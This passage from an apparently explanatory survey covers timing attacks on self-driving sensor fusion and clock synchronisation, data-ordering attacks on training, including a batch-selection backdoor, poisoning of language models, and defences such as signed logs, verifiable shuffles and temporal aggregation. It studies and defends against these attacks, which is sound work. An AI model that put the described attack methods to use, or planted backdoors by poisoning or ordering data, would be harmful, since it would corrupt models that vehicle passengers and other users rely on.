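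Sequence numbers still give the order within each stream, but they don't show which position reading belongs with picture 412. If the reward program matches readings to pictures by timestamp, a clock error makes it attach a correctly computed reward to the wrong step. The program then signs the record, and the signature binds the reward to that wrong step.

### Pairing readings by time

Many self-driving cars combine cameras with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding objects. Cameras typically take 30 to 60 pictures a second and LiDARs make 10 to 20 scans, so a scan rarely has a picture from exactly the same moment. The program that combines them picks the closest match:

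partner of picture i = the scan k with the smallest |timestamp of picture i − timestamp of scan k|

It accepts the pair only if the gap is within a set tolerance. ROS 2, the robot software whose scheduler Sarkar and colleagues considered, includes a standard tool for this check.

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scan that should be timestamped 163 milliseconds but arrives with 183. Suppose the camera took pictures at 160 and 185 milliseconds.

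| Picture taken at | Gap from the true time, 163 ms | Gap from the false timestamp, 183 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 160 ms | 3 ms | 23 ms |
| 185 ms | 22 ms | 2 ms |

The program pairs the scan with the later picture, although they are really 22 milliseconds apart. A stricter tolerance would not help, because the apparent gap of 2 milliseconds is smaller than the gap in the correct pair.

### Three ways to break the pairing

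Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack, DejaVu, that changes when a car's sensor readings seem to have been made but leaves the pictures and scans themselves unchanged. It works if any one of three common assumptions fails: that the car's clocks agree, that each sensor unit reports the true time, and that the messaging software delivers only authentic, fresh messages.

The clock attack ran on a network of four Raspberry Pi computers. Two replayed recorded pictures and scans about ten times a second, a third paired them with a tolerance of 100 milliseconds, and the fourth belonged to the attacker. In the synchronisation protocol, devices follow whichever clock advertises the best quality. The attacker's computer advertised a better clock than the others, became the master, and set the time back by 0.2 seconds every 0.22 seconds.

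ROS 2 does not let a sensor publish a message dated earlier than its last one, so both sensors stopped publishing until their clocks caught up. Readings from before and after the pause then had nearly the same timestamps, although they were taken at least 0.2 seconds apart. The two sensors also recovered at different speeds. As a result, the program accepted pairs of readings that were further apart in time than its tolerance allowed.

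Shahriar and colleagues added 5 seconds to the timestamps of eleven genuine scans to imitate a sensor unit that reports false times, and the program matched the scans with the wrong pictures.

Researchers attacked the messaging in Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a simulated map of a Tokyo district. Their program recorded LiDAR scans and republished old ones with new timestamps, each just before the next genuine scan was due. In one scenario, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed.

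### What one late frame does

Shahriar and colleagues also measured the effect on three trained models, using recorded drives. Two of the models, MVXNet and BEVFusion, detect objects in three dimensions. They tested MVXNet on KITTI, a dataset from Karlsruhe, and BEVFusion on nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore. The table shows the two models' scores for detecting cars, out of 100.

| Stream delayed by one frame | MVXNet | BEVFusion |
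|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera | Almost unchanged | About 82 |
| LiDAR | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both | About the same as LiDAR alone | 9.6 |

A single late LiDAR frame cut MVXNet's score by 88.5%. A frame in KITTI lasts about 100 milliseconds, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres in that time. The model therefore places objects near where they used to be, and only boxes close to the true position count towards the score.

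Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks (Artifact)* that LiDAR was much more sensitive to delay than the camera, and that models that combine the sensors' data early were more robust. MVXNet combines the data early and still lost more than BEVFusion, but the two ran on different datasets, so this comparison can't confirm or refute that finding.

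The third model, MMF-JDT, tracks cars from frame to frame, and the camera mattered more for this model. Delaying the pictures by three frames cut tracking accuracy by 73%. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that tracking depends less on exact positions, and that pictures are better than sparse laser points for telling cars apart.

Delaying both of the tracker's sensors by five frames reduced its accuracy by only 1.4%, because the pictures and scans still matched and stayed in order. Random delays of up to five frames, different for each sensor, reduced it by 60.5%. Even the equal delay could be dangerous on the road, because the car would plan its path from positions half a second old.

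The study did not include a physical vehicle, and the authors expect unpredictable delays in a real network to make the attack harder to aim. Researchers are still working out how to measure a program's tolerance for misalignment. *Sync or Sink?* (2024) defined three kinds of robustness to it. In *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion* (2026), Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues let designers specify which readings belong together, which gave more accurate robustness estimates for a camera and LiDAR system.

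### What a signature would have stopped

Suppose each sensor signs its readings, including their timestamps.

| Assumption | Attack | Result with signed readings |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks agree | The attacker's computer becomes the master clock | The sensors sign the wrong time, and the signatures are valid |
| Sensor units are honest | The attacker takes over the LiDAR unit | The unit signs a false time, and the signature is valid |
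| Messages are authentic and fresh | The attacker republishes an old scan with a new timestamp | The signature no longer fits, and the receiver rejects the scan |

Signing the readings stops only the attack on messaging. If the attacker republished the scan with its old timestamp, the signature would still be valid, but the sequence number would reveal the replay. Also authenticating the clock messages would have kept the fourth Raspberry Pi from becoming the master, if the Pi had no valid key. Authentication would not have stopped an attacker from delaying the real master's messages.

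### Does a wrong clock spoil learning?

Shahriar and colleagues delayed only the test data, after the models had been trained, so we can only infer that misaligned data would also harm a model during training. Two other studies are relevant to that inference, though neither involved an attack on clocks.

*On the effect of clock offsets and quantization on learning-based adversarial games* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2024) analyses a reinforcement learning algorithm whose measurements come from slightly different moments. It proves that the algorithm still converges close to the desired policy if the timing errors stay below a threshold and the measurements change smoothly.

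As with late rewards, a clock error does less harm when the readings change gradually. The model car moved from 9 to 2 centimetres from the lane centre in half a second, a rate of 14 centimetres a second. At that speed, a clock error of 50 milliseconds changes the position reading by 0.7 centimetres and the reward by only 0.07.

Medical researchers often sort irregular patient records into fixed time windows before training. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) studies how this affects training, using data from a diabetes simulator and from a simple game in which the player crosses a grid without touching lava. In one simulated patient's record, averaging within these windows made an increase in insulin appear to come before the meal it followed.

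In the grid game, only policies trained on the original timing beat the expert that produced the data. The diabetes results were broadly similar. A standard method for predicting performance from stored data failed to reveal the damage. For diabetes policies trained on the time windows, it predicted scores 1.5 to 3 times those of the policy that produced the data, but they actually did no better or did worse.

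Averaging changes the values as well as the timing, so it can't show the effect of timing alone. A second version of the data is more informative because it kept the true measurements but recorded a decision at every time step, even when the expert had left an earlier decision in place. Training on this version also gave worse policies than training on the original data. An attacker who shifts a clock would distort the data differently, so the size of the effect may differ.

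### Signed messages that set the wrong time

The position sensor can correct its clock by exchanging messages with the car's computer. The Precision Time Protocol (PTP), whose variant for cars is called gPTP, works roughly like this:

1. The computer sends a message at time t₁ on its own clock.
2. The sensor receives it at t₂ on the sensor's clock.
3. The sensor sends a reply at t₃ on its clock.
4. The computer receives the reply at t₄ on its clock and sends the sensor this time.

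The sensor then calculates how far ahead its clock is:

offset = ((t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)) / 2

This is correct only if both messages take equally long. Suppose the sensor's clock is 10 milliseconds ahead and a message normally takes 2 milliseconds (the numbers follow an example from Annessi and colleagues). An attacker then delays the reply so that it takes 8 milliseconds.

| | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ | t₄ | Calculated offset |
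|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Reply delayed | 0 | 12 | 20 | 18 | 7 |

The sensor sets its clock back by 7 milliseconds instead of 10 and stays 3 ahead. In general,

error in the offset = (delay to the sensor − delay back) / 2

which here is (2 − 8) / 2 = −3.

Signing the messages does not help, because a signature covers a message's contents but not its travel time. All four times in the second row are accurate clock readings. They would be the same if the clock were 7 milliseconds ahead and each message took 5 milliseconds, so the sensor can't distinguish the two cases.

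Encrypting PTP messages does not stop an attacker from identifying and delaying them. Annessi and colleagues recognised encrypted messages by their length, timing and direction. When they delayed the selected messages by 50 milliseconds, the clock went wrong by about 25 milliseconds. An attacker can also delay everything travelling in one direction, without recognising any messages.

An abrupt delay makes the clock jump visibly. When Annessi and colleagues instead increased the delay gradually, by one part per million, the clock didn't jump, but it was wrong by more than 7 milliseconds after two hours. That error is too large for a power grid that needs accuracy to within microseconds. In the model car, an attack at this rate would take about 14 hours to shift the clock by the time between two pictures.

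### Putting a limit on the error

The sensor can limit the damage if it knows the shortest time in which a message can travel each way. The error is then at most

(round trip − shortest delay out − shortest delay back) / 2

The delayed exchange had a round trip of 10 milliseconds, and the shortest delay is 2 milliseconds each way, so the clock error can be at most 3 milliseconds, which is exactly the error the attacker caused. Suppose the model car's network takes at least 1 millisecond each way and the sensor rejects any exchange longer than 12 milliseconds. Then no accepted exchange can set the clock wrong by more than 5 milliseconds, a tenth of the time between pictures. If an attacker blocked every exchange, the clocks would drift apart by only about 36 milliseconds an hour.

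Annessi and colleagues conclude that clock synchronisation over an untrusted network can be precise (accurate to within 10 microseconds) or secure against delay attacks, but not both. The car needs far less precision than that, so it can accept the looser limit that security requires.

Narula and Humphreys (2017) proved a seemingly more hopeful result in *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization*. Two-way synchronisation is secure if the signals are unforgeable, no faster route exists, and the normal round-trip time is known accurately in advance. A direct radio link between fixed stations can come close to meeting these conditions, since nothing travels faster than light, but delays in an ordinary data network vary too much. They also showed that one-way signals, such as satellite time, can't be fully secured, because the receiver has no round trip to measure. A satellite receiver is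 therefore useful for checking another clock, but it can't prove the time.

A second network path can reveal unequal delays. *PTPsec* (Finkenzeller, Butowski and colleagues, 2024) sends one message out by the usual path and back by the spare path, then another out by the spare path and back by the usual one. Suppose the usual path takes 2 milliseconds out and 8 back, and the spare path takes 3 each way. The two loops take 2 + 3 = 5 and 3 + 8 = 11 milliseconds. Half the difference is 3 milliseconds, which the sensor adds to its calculated offset of 7 to get the correct offset of 10.

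In a test on real hardware, a delay of 500 microseconds made the clock wrong by 250 microseconds, while ordinary PTP showed an offset of zero. PTPsec detected the full 500 microseconds within five exchanges (about five seconds) and corrected the clock. PTPsec needs at least one spare path with equal delays in both directions. An attacker who controls both paths can add opposite delays that cancel out in the measurement. Each spare path adds four messages to the usual four in every exchange.

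In *Time as an Attack Surface*, Davis recommends comparing several independent time sources and limiting how fast software may adjust a clock. Davis warns that many systems always trust one preferred source and silently correct any disagreement, which can hide an attack. Limiting the adjustment rate stops sudden jumps, but an attack that shifts the clock as slowly as one part per million looks like normal drift.

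### A pause between the sensor and the clock

A timestamp can be wrong even if the clock is right. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose programs and data the operating system can't alter. In *WIP: Interrupt Attack on TEE-Protected Robotic Vehicles*, Luo and Suh (2022) assume the timestamping program runs in such an area, with a secure connection to the sensor and a trusted clock. The program reads the sensor, then the clock.

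The operating system still decides when programs run. Like the scheduler that held up the reward program, a compromised operating system can interrupt the program between the two readings, so that an old measurement gets a current timestamp. Luo and Suh used this method to make timestamps hundreds of milliseconds late, and sometimes more than a second.

They then imitated the pauses on a simulated robot moving at up to half a metre a second. In a straight corridor, its largest deviation from a straight line rose from 0.17 metres without an attack to 0.65 metres with 100-millisecond pauses. In another test, in which the robot also used LiDAR to locate itself, 60-millisecond pauses kept it from reaching its destination. The error in an obstacle's position is the vehicle's speed times the timestamp error. At 30 metres a second, a timestamp error of 100 milliseconds produces a position error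 of 3 metres, most of the width of a lane.

The direct remedy is to block interrupts while the program takes both readings, but not all commercial processors with protected areas allow this. Earlier systems that Luo and Suh cite read the clock twice, before and after the work. If the two times are 100 milliseconds apart, the receiver can reject the measurement. Reading the clock twice does not show how long a measurement waited before the program started to read it, so it is better for the sensor's hardware to record the time at capture.

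That hardware clock needs protection too. According to Davis, heat, voltage changes and electromagnetic interference can alter its speed without anyone touching the software.

### Checking whether the contents match

A receiver can also compare the sensors' measurements. If the camera shows a car directly ahead and the LiDAR places it two metres to the left, the readings may come from different moments. This check doesn't depend on the timestamps, so it can work even if a sensor unit signs a false time.

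Shahriar and colleagues built such a detector. It converts pictures and scans into a common numerical form and measures how similar they are across three consecutive messages. They trained it only on data without attacks, so that it would flag anything unusual. They report its results as AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attacked sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

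| Attack | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Random delays are harder to detect than equal delays because some pairs still match by chance. They also did far more damage to tracking, so the detector is weaker against the attack that harms tracking more.

An AUC of 0.88 may also be too low for continuous use. At ten pairs a second, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of normal pairs would raise six false alarms a minute. The AUC does not show how many attacks the detector would catch at that false-alarm rate.

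Comparing two sensors is also unlikely to reveal an attack that delays both by the same amount, since their readings still agree. Shahriar and colleagues suggest checking them against measurements of the vehicle's own motion. In the model car, turning the wheels left should soon change both the picture and the position reading. If both change half a second late, they no longer match the steering, even though they still match each other.

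## Does the protection last once data are stored and shuffled?

Most training on stored data ignores the order in which the data arrived. The model car takes 72,000 pictures in an hour of driving, and consecutive pictures are almost identical. The training program therefore shuffles them, splits them into batches of, say, 32, and updates the weights once per batch. One pass through all 2,250 batches is an epoch, and the program usually reshuffles the pictures before the next epoch.

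A perfect log of the drive records that picture 412 came after picture 411, but not which pictures were used first in training or who chose them. The live receiver's rule of accepting only the next sequence number doesn't help, because a legitimate shuffle breaks it at almost every step and a harmful order can look just as jumbled.

### Why the order matters

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and two training examples. The loss, which measures the model's error, is (θ − 1)²/2 for example A and (θ + 1)²/2 for example B. A's loss is lowest at θ = 1, B's loss is lowest at θ = −1, and the average of the two losses is lowest at θ = 0. Training starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.5, so each update subtracts half the slope of the current example's loss from θ.

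| Order | Start | After the first update | After the second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| B, then A | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The last example has more influence because the first update moves θ away from the second example's best value, which makes the second slope steeper (1.5 instead of 1).

The same thing happens with many weights and many batches. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, separate out the part of an epoch's result that depends on order. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the method of updating weights batch by batch.) If η is the step size, then

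θ after the epoch = θ − η × Σ gⱼ + η² × Σ Hⱼgₖ + terms in η³ and higher powers

Here gⱼ is the slope of batch j's loss at the starting weights, and Hⱼ is its curvature, or how fast that slope changes. The first sum is the same for any batch order. The second sum covers all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j, so it changes with the order.

In the example, the two starting slopes are −1 and 1, so the first sum is 0. Both curvatures are 1, so the second term is 0.25 times the slope of whichever example comes first, which gives the −0.25 or 0.25 in the table. A step size of 0.05 would shrink the gap between the two results from 0.5 to 0.005. But an epoch of 2,250 batches has about 2.5 million pairs of batches, and an attacker can look for an order in which the pairs' effects add up instead of cancelling.

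### An attack that uses only genuine data

Shumailov and colleagues were the first to show that an attacker can do this in practice. Their attacker needs no access to the model but controls how data reach the learner, for example through the operating system, the disk or the software that draws the random sample. During the first epoch, the attacker only records the data and uses them to train a smaller stand-in model. After that, the attacker ranks the data by the stand-in's losses and delivers them in a harmful order, such as from lowest loss to highest.

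The attacker can reorder whole batches, or reshuffle the items so that they fall into different batches. Either way, the learner still trains on every item once per epoch. The table shows the best test accuracy, in per cent, across four harmful orders. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and AG News is a collection of news texts.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
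|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Reordering batches | 78–80 | 51–54 | 90–92 |
| Reshuffling items | 26–31 | 18–31 | 57–89 |

Reshuffling does more damage because it fills some batches with easy items and others with hard ones. A random batch of 32 pictures resembles the whole dataset fairly well, but a batch of only hard pictures doesn't. The results for photographs are worse than they look, because the networks reached these scores in the first epoch, while the attacker was still recording, and did about as well as guessing in almost all later epochs.

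The reordering results probably overstate the effect of order. Normal training crops and rotates each photograph differently in every epoch, whereas this attacker replays the batches from the first epoch with the same crops. When Shumailov and colleagues drew new batches and crops for each epoch, reordering left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 89% to 90%, but reshuffling still cut it to between 11% and 35%.

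The effects of a brief attack can last long after it ends. In one test, the attacker interfered only in epoch 10, and the network was still 3 percentage points behind at epoch 100.

The third kind of attack replaces items, so that some appear repeatedly and others not at all. Shumailov and colleagues used it to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger. The attacker privately adds the trigger to some pictures and computes the weight update they would cause, then searches random batches of genuine pictures for one that causes nearly the same update. The attacker gives that batch to the learner, which never trains on a picture that contains the trigger.

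| Trigger | Attacker can read the model | Attacker uses a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Flag-like pattern | 91% ± 13 | 56% ± 20 |
| Nine white lines | 34% ± 7 | 18% ± 4 |

The percentages are the share of test pictures containing the trigger that the network put in the attacker's class, using batches of 32. This share was about 11% without an attack and 99.7% when the training pictures contained the trigger. The ± figures are standard deviations across target classes, so success depended heavily on which class the attacker wanted. Both triggers were conspicuous, changing 30% of the picture. The attack also uses some pictures too often, so counting how many times the learner saw each picture could expose it.

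### How strong is the effect?

A more recent attack had a much smaller effect. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, assume an attacker who can read the model and chooses only the first few training examples. The attacker picks each one to lower the weights of one layer, hoping that some of that layer's neurons will get stuck at zero and stop learning. Ordering 100 of 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%. Each condition had only one run, and ordering 20 pictures did more lasting harm than ordering 50, so chance may explain part of the difference.

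The largest effect comes from an experiment without an attacker. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained the same network on the same examples of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. When LeDoux reshuffled the examples every epoch, the network got 0.30% of the test questions right after 5,000 epochs. When the order stayed the same in every epoch, the network reached 99.5% in fewer than 700 epochs with each of two orders, but did not learn at all with a third.

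LeDoux also estimated that about 85% of the total size of the updates in each epoch depended on the order of the data, even with random shuffling. Most of these effects cancel under random shuffling, so the 85% is not the share of a network's learning that comes from the order. The task was a single arithmetic problem, so the figures may not carry over to images.

One of the two successful orders was a random order that LeDoux drew once and reused. A random shuffle can therefore have a systematic effect if the program repeats it, which is a good reason to draw a new order for each epoch.

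### A shuffle that others can check

The defence needed depends on which parts of the system the defender trusts. A laboratory that trusts its training program but not its disks can let the program choose the order. The program requests a specific picture, such as number 51,207, hashes the data it receives and compares the result with the signed hash for that picture. If the disk returns a different picture, the check fails.

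The program's random numbers also have to be hard to predict. A pseudorandom generator computes its whole sequence from a starting number, the seed, so anyone who guesses the seed can work out the shuffled order in advance. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) found machine-learning software that took its seed from a fixed piece of text or the system time. Their tool, RNGGuard, replaces insecure random functions, but it isn't designed to show an outsider which order the program used.

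An outsider who doesn't trust the trainer needs a shuffle that anyone can repeat:

1. The trainer hashes every record, including its label, computes the Merkle root and registers it with a date.
2. The trainer names a future value from a public randomness beacon, then waits for the beacon to publish it.
3. For each epoch, the program hashes the root, the beacon value and the epoch number together to get a seed.
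4. A published shuffling method turns the seed into an order, and the program cuts the list into batches.
5. The program logs the identifiers of the records in each batch and signs the log.
6. An auditor repeats steps 3 and 4 and compares the result with the log.

A small mistake in step 4 can exclude a record. For example, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *zkUnlearner* choosing a record by dividing a random value by one less than the number of records and keeping the remainder. With 100 records, there are only 99 possible remainders, so one record can never be chosen.

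Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, built the first part of this procedure to choose which records a data owner must show to an auditor. Their beacon publishes a value every three seconds, and several independent servers record when the owner's commitment arrived. The method uses the second value published after the owner signs. Committing to 100,000 records took 0.2 seconds. Using the method for training would mainly mean shuffling the whole list instead of drawing a sample.

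### Why the trainer shouldn't choose the seed

A trainer who chooses the shuffling seed can try many and keep the most convenient. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) limit this by computing the seed from the hashes of all the records and a 32-bit number. Changing one bit of one record then gives an unrelated order, so a trainer can't tailor the data to a known order. The trainer still picks the 32-bit number, which allows several experiments on the same data but leaves about 4.3 billion seeds to search. About 1,200 of those seeds will put ten particular pictures in a chosen order, though not necessarily next to each other.

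*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a version that derives the shuffle order from the Merkle root alone. A trainer could add a dummy record, check the new order, and repeat until a favorable one appears. Using a beacon value published later prevents this because the trainer has to fix the data before seeing any order. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) similarly takes its seed from the previous block of a blockchain, so nobody can know the order before that block exists.

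Even with a beacon, a trainer could register five versions of the dataset, wait for the draw and show only the best result. Karamuk and colleagues calculated how much this helps a dishonest data owner. If 10 of 1,000 records are bad and the auditor sees 100, the owner has a 35% chance of escaping detection with one attempt and an 88% chance with five secret ones.

Their remedy is to allow only one commitment for each name, such as "run 7", that the auditor has approved in advance. The auditor then asks the servers directly what the owner registered, so the owner can't secretly abandon a bad draw. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest. A trainer who needs ten runs can register ten names, and the auditor will know about all of them.

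Wang and colleagues show why a trainer might want control over the batches. A company asked to remove someone's picture from its training data could retrain without the picture, but search for batches that cause nearly the same updates as batches with it. If one of 256 records is withdrawn and each batch holds ten, the company has about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ possible batches to choose from. If it doesn't control the shuffle, it has only the 26 batches the shuffle produces each epoch.

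Random batches don't help if the dataset contains a near copy of the withdrawn picture. In the car's data, picture 412 has near copies on both sides, so deleting only that picture would change little. Wang and colleagues propose flagging records whose updates are too similar to the withdrawn record's.

### Did training really follow the order?

A correct log shows which order the trainer should have used. To confirm that the weights came from that order, an auditor has to repeat some of the training. Berghoff suggests saving the weights at regular intervals and putting them into the signed hash tree along with the batch identifiers. The auditor picks some of the intervals at random, retrains from the saved weights and compares the results. If the trainer falsified *a* of *m* intervals and the auditor checks *v*, the chance of missing the fraud is about

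(1 − a/m)ᵛ ≈ e^(−av/m)

If 5 of 2,500 training intervals are false and the auditor checks 50, the auditor misses the fraud about 90% of the time. Catching it with 95% probability would require repeating about 45% of the training. The choice of intervals must also be unpredictable, which is another use for a beacon.

Berghoff points out that a trainer can also lie about how many updates an interval contained. A false count for a single interval could hide a lot of extra training, and the auditor can't be sure of the count without repeating that interval.

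Honest training runs may also give slightly different results, because processors round numbers differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer logs how it rounded each value. The auditor rebuilds the batches from shared randomness, rounds the values the same way and computes a Merkle root of the whole run to compare with the trainer's.

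Choi and colleagues found a test that takes less computation. Language models temporarily do better on text they have just seen, so each set of saved weights should fit the latest data unusually well. Their new tests used 1% of the data and took 1.3% as much computation as the original training. However, the test can show only that a record belongs to the right interval, not its position within that interval. Their intervals were 1,000 updates long, so the records in one could be put in a harmful order without the test detecting it. Retraining the interval can reveal such an order.

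### Replay buffers

A replay buffer is harder to audit than a fixed dataset because it grows during training. Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, since nobody knows the data in advance. But they extend it to data that arrive in large blocks, with a new seed for each block. The car could use this version if it learned only between drives and treated each drive as a block.

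If the car learns while driving, a public seed can provide a random number for each draw, but the buffer's contents determine which tuple that number selects. Suppose the learner chooses tuples in proportion to its latest error on each, much as Kendall and colleagues' car favoured tuples with large errors. An attacker who changes one stored error from 1 to 4 quadruples that tuple's weight in the draw.

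| Tuple | True error | Numbers that select it | Altered error | Numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 | 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 4 | 0 to 0.57 |
| 411 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 1 | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| 412 | 2 | 0.50 to 1 | 2 | 0.71 to 1 |

The random number 0.40 should select tuple 411 but now selects 410, although the number and all three tuples are genuine. The auditor therefore needs the stored errors too. Those errors depend on the weights at the time, so the auditor must retrain from a saved copy to confirm them.

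Drawing every tuple with equal probability removes this problem, but the auditor still has to know how many tuples the buffer held at each draw. A random number of 0.40 selects the 400th tuple in a buffer of 1,000 but the 800th in a buffer of 2,000. The learner could log every addition, deletion, draw and change of error in a single hash chain, so that their order is clear.

The car takes 60 steps in the three seconds between two beacon values, so the learner would have to derive many random numbers from each value. Anyone who sees the value can derive the same numbers and predict the next three seconds of draws. An attacker who controls when tuples enter the buffer could then place one in a position that the learner is about to draw. The learner can prevent this by drawing only from tuples that it committed to before the beacon value appeared. New tuples would have to wait a few seconds,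 which matters little in a buffer that holds an hour of driving.

### Checking data as they load

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) checks a dataset every time the training program loads it, not just once on arrival. It hashes the data on the same graphics processor that trains the model, and it handles shuffled data by adding up the hashes of the individual records.

With the toy hashes 15, 10 and 74 and a total that keeps only the last two digits, the sum is 99 in any order. If the loader skips the second record and uses the first twice, the sum becomes 04. At the end of the epoch, the program compares its total with the one the data provider signed. If the data come from several providers, it keeps a separate total for each.

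Sentry can therefore detect altered, missing and repeated records, but not a harmful order, because reordering and reshuffling leave the total unchanged. The check also finishes only after the last batch, when the learner has already trained on all the data, so a failed check would mean going back to weights saved before the epoch.

Gan and Ghodsi measured how much of the time for loading and preparing data went into these checks, using batches of 32.

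| Dataset | Sentry | Checks on the main processor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures) | 13% | 41% |
| Hellaswag (text) | 5% | 76% |

These figures are not shares of total training time, which also includes the weight updates. Storing a hash and a source label for each record made the picture dataset 6.5% larger and the text dataset 5% larger. Increasing the number of providers from 1 to 128 made the checks take 15% longer.

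*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) proposes signing the output of every stage between raw recordings and training. Its example is a network that recognises vehicles by sound. Relabelling 48 recordings of trucks as cars, 0.5% of the dataset, made the network mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks are rare in the data.

In the proposed defence, each leaf of a Merkle tree covers a recording's identifier, its label, and the hashes of its sound file and processed features. If anyone changes a label after signing, the training program stops before loading any data. Sentry signs with an elliptic-curve method, so the doubts about 256-bit curves may affect it, whereas Dahme uses ML-DSA-65, one of NIST's post-quantum standards.

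Dahme reports no measurements of the time or storage this takes. Each stage would need only one signature, so most of the computation would probably be hashing. The design doesn't cover the shuffle, but a trainer could add it as one more signed stage, with the list of batch identifiers as its output.

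## Can trustworthy dates limit data poisoning?

A signed dataset can still contain false data that an attacker supplied before it was signed. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts, alters or removes training data to change what a model learns. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general or to cause a mistake on one chosen input.

Most defences assume a limit on the number of poisoned samples. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) argue that these defences often tolerate poisoning of no more than 0.1% of the dataset, while anyone who can post one poisoned page online can usually post many more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that an attacker needs about as many poisoned documents for a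 large dataset as for a small one.

Wang and Feizi therefore let the attacker add or remove any amount of data, but only within a certain period.

### Earliness and duration

Each sample has a date on which it became available for collection. Wang and Feizi count time in whole periods, such as months, and measure an attack in two ways:

earliness = last month of collection − month of the earliest poisoned sample + 1

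duration = month of the latest poisoned sample − month of the earliest poisoned sample + 1

Samples that the attacker removed also count as poisoned. Suppose a company collects news headlines through December, and an attacker adds false ones from May through July. The earliness, counted from the first poisoned month to the end of collection, is 12 − 5 + 1 = 8 months. The duration, counted from the first poisoned month to the last, is 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 months. Neither depends on how many headlines the attacker added.

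### One classifier per month

Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, works like this:

1. At the end of each month, the company trains one new classifier, using only data from the last n months.
2. The latest k classifiers each vote on a new headline's category.
3. The category with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the category that comes first in a fixed list wins.

Suppose k is 24. An attack that began in May can have affected only the eight classifiers trained since then. The other 16 are older than the attack. In the worst case, the attacker controls all eight newer votes and gives them to the strongest rival category. The prediction is safe if the winner would still win. In symbols, the theorem requires for every rival category y′ that

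A(y) ≥ A(y′) + min(τ, k) + tie

Here y is the winning category, τ is the greatest earliness the defender wants to withstand, and A counts the votes of the k − τ older classifiers. The last term is 1 if y′ would win a tie against y, and 0 if not. For τ = 8, the 16 older votes could fall like this:

| Older votes for the winner | Older votes for the strongest rival | Most votes the rival can reach | Is the prediction safe? |
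|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3 | 11 | Yes |
| 12 | 4 | 12 | Only if the winner also wins ties |
| 11 | 5 | 13 | No |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | Yes |

In the last row, the other six older votes went to six different categories, so no rival gets close.

Duration is harder to defend against, because an attack that has already ended could have affected classifiers anywhere among the 24. An attack lasting τ months affects up to τ + n − 1 classifiers in a row, since each month's data goes into n of them. The defender has to check every possible position of that run. If the vote is 19 to 5 and n is 1, a six-month attack can at worst change it to 13 to 11, which leaves the prediction the same. If n is 6, the same attack can reach 11 classifiers and change the vote to 8 to 16.

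The calculation needs only the votes, and it also works if someone has already poisoned the data. With the older votes at 13 to 3, an attack that began in May can't have decided the result, even if nobody knows which headlines were false.

Poisoned data also stops affecting the votes eventually, after two years when k = 24 and n = 1. There is no such guarantee for a single model that keeps training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) studied whether the effects of poisoning a language model's first training stage survive later training meant to make the model safe and helpful. Later researchers cite it as evidence that backdoors can survive.

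### Six years of headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017, in 41 categories. A pretrained language model turned each headline into 768 numbers, and a simple classifier learned to predict the category from them. For each of the last 35 months, they used only earlier data to predict the categories of that month's headlines.

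An undefended classifier trained on only the latest month got 54.09% of the headlines right. Training it on the latest twelve months lowered accuracy to 53.15%, because the news changes. Accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%, while accuracy on travel rose from 52% to 62%.

Temporal aggregation lost little accuracy with n = 1 and k = 24. For a share of the headlines that was sizeable relative to the 54.09%, the correct prediction was provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months, but the other headlines had no such guarantee.

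Wang and Feizi calculated the guarantees from the votes of classifiers trained on data they assumed to be clean, without running any attacks. The calculation assumes that an attacker completely controls every affected classifier, which a real attacker probably wouldn't. The method also suited this task unusually well, because one month of headlines (about 2,700 on average) was enough to train a classifier as good as one trained on a year of them. A task that needs years of data for one good model would lose more accuracy.

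### Who sets the date?

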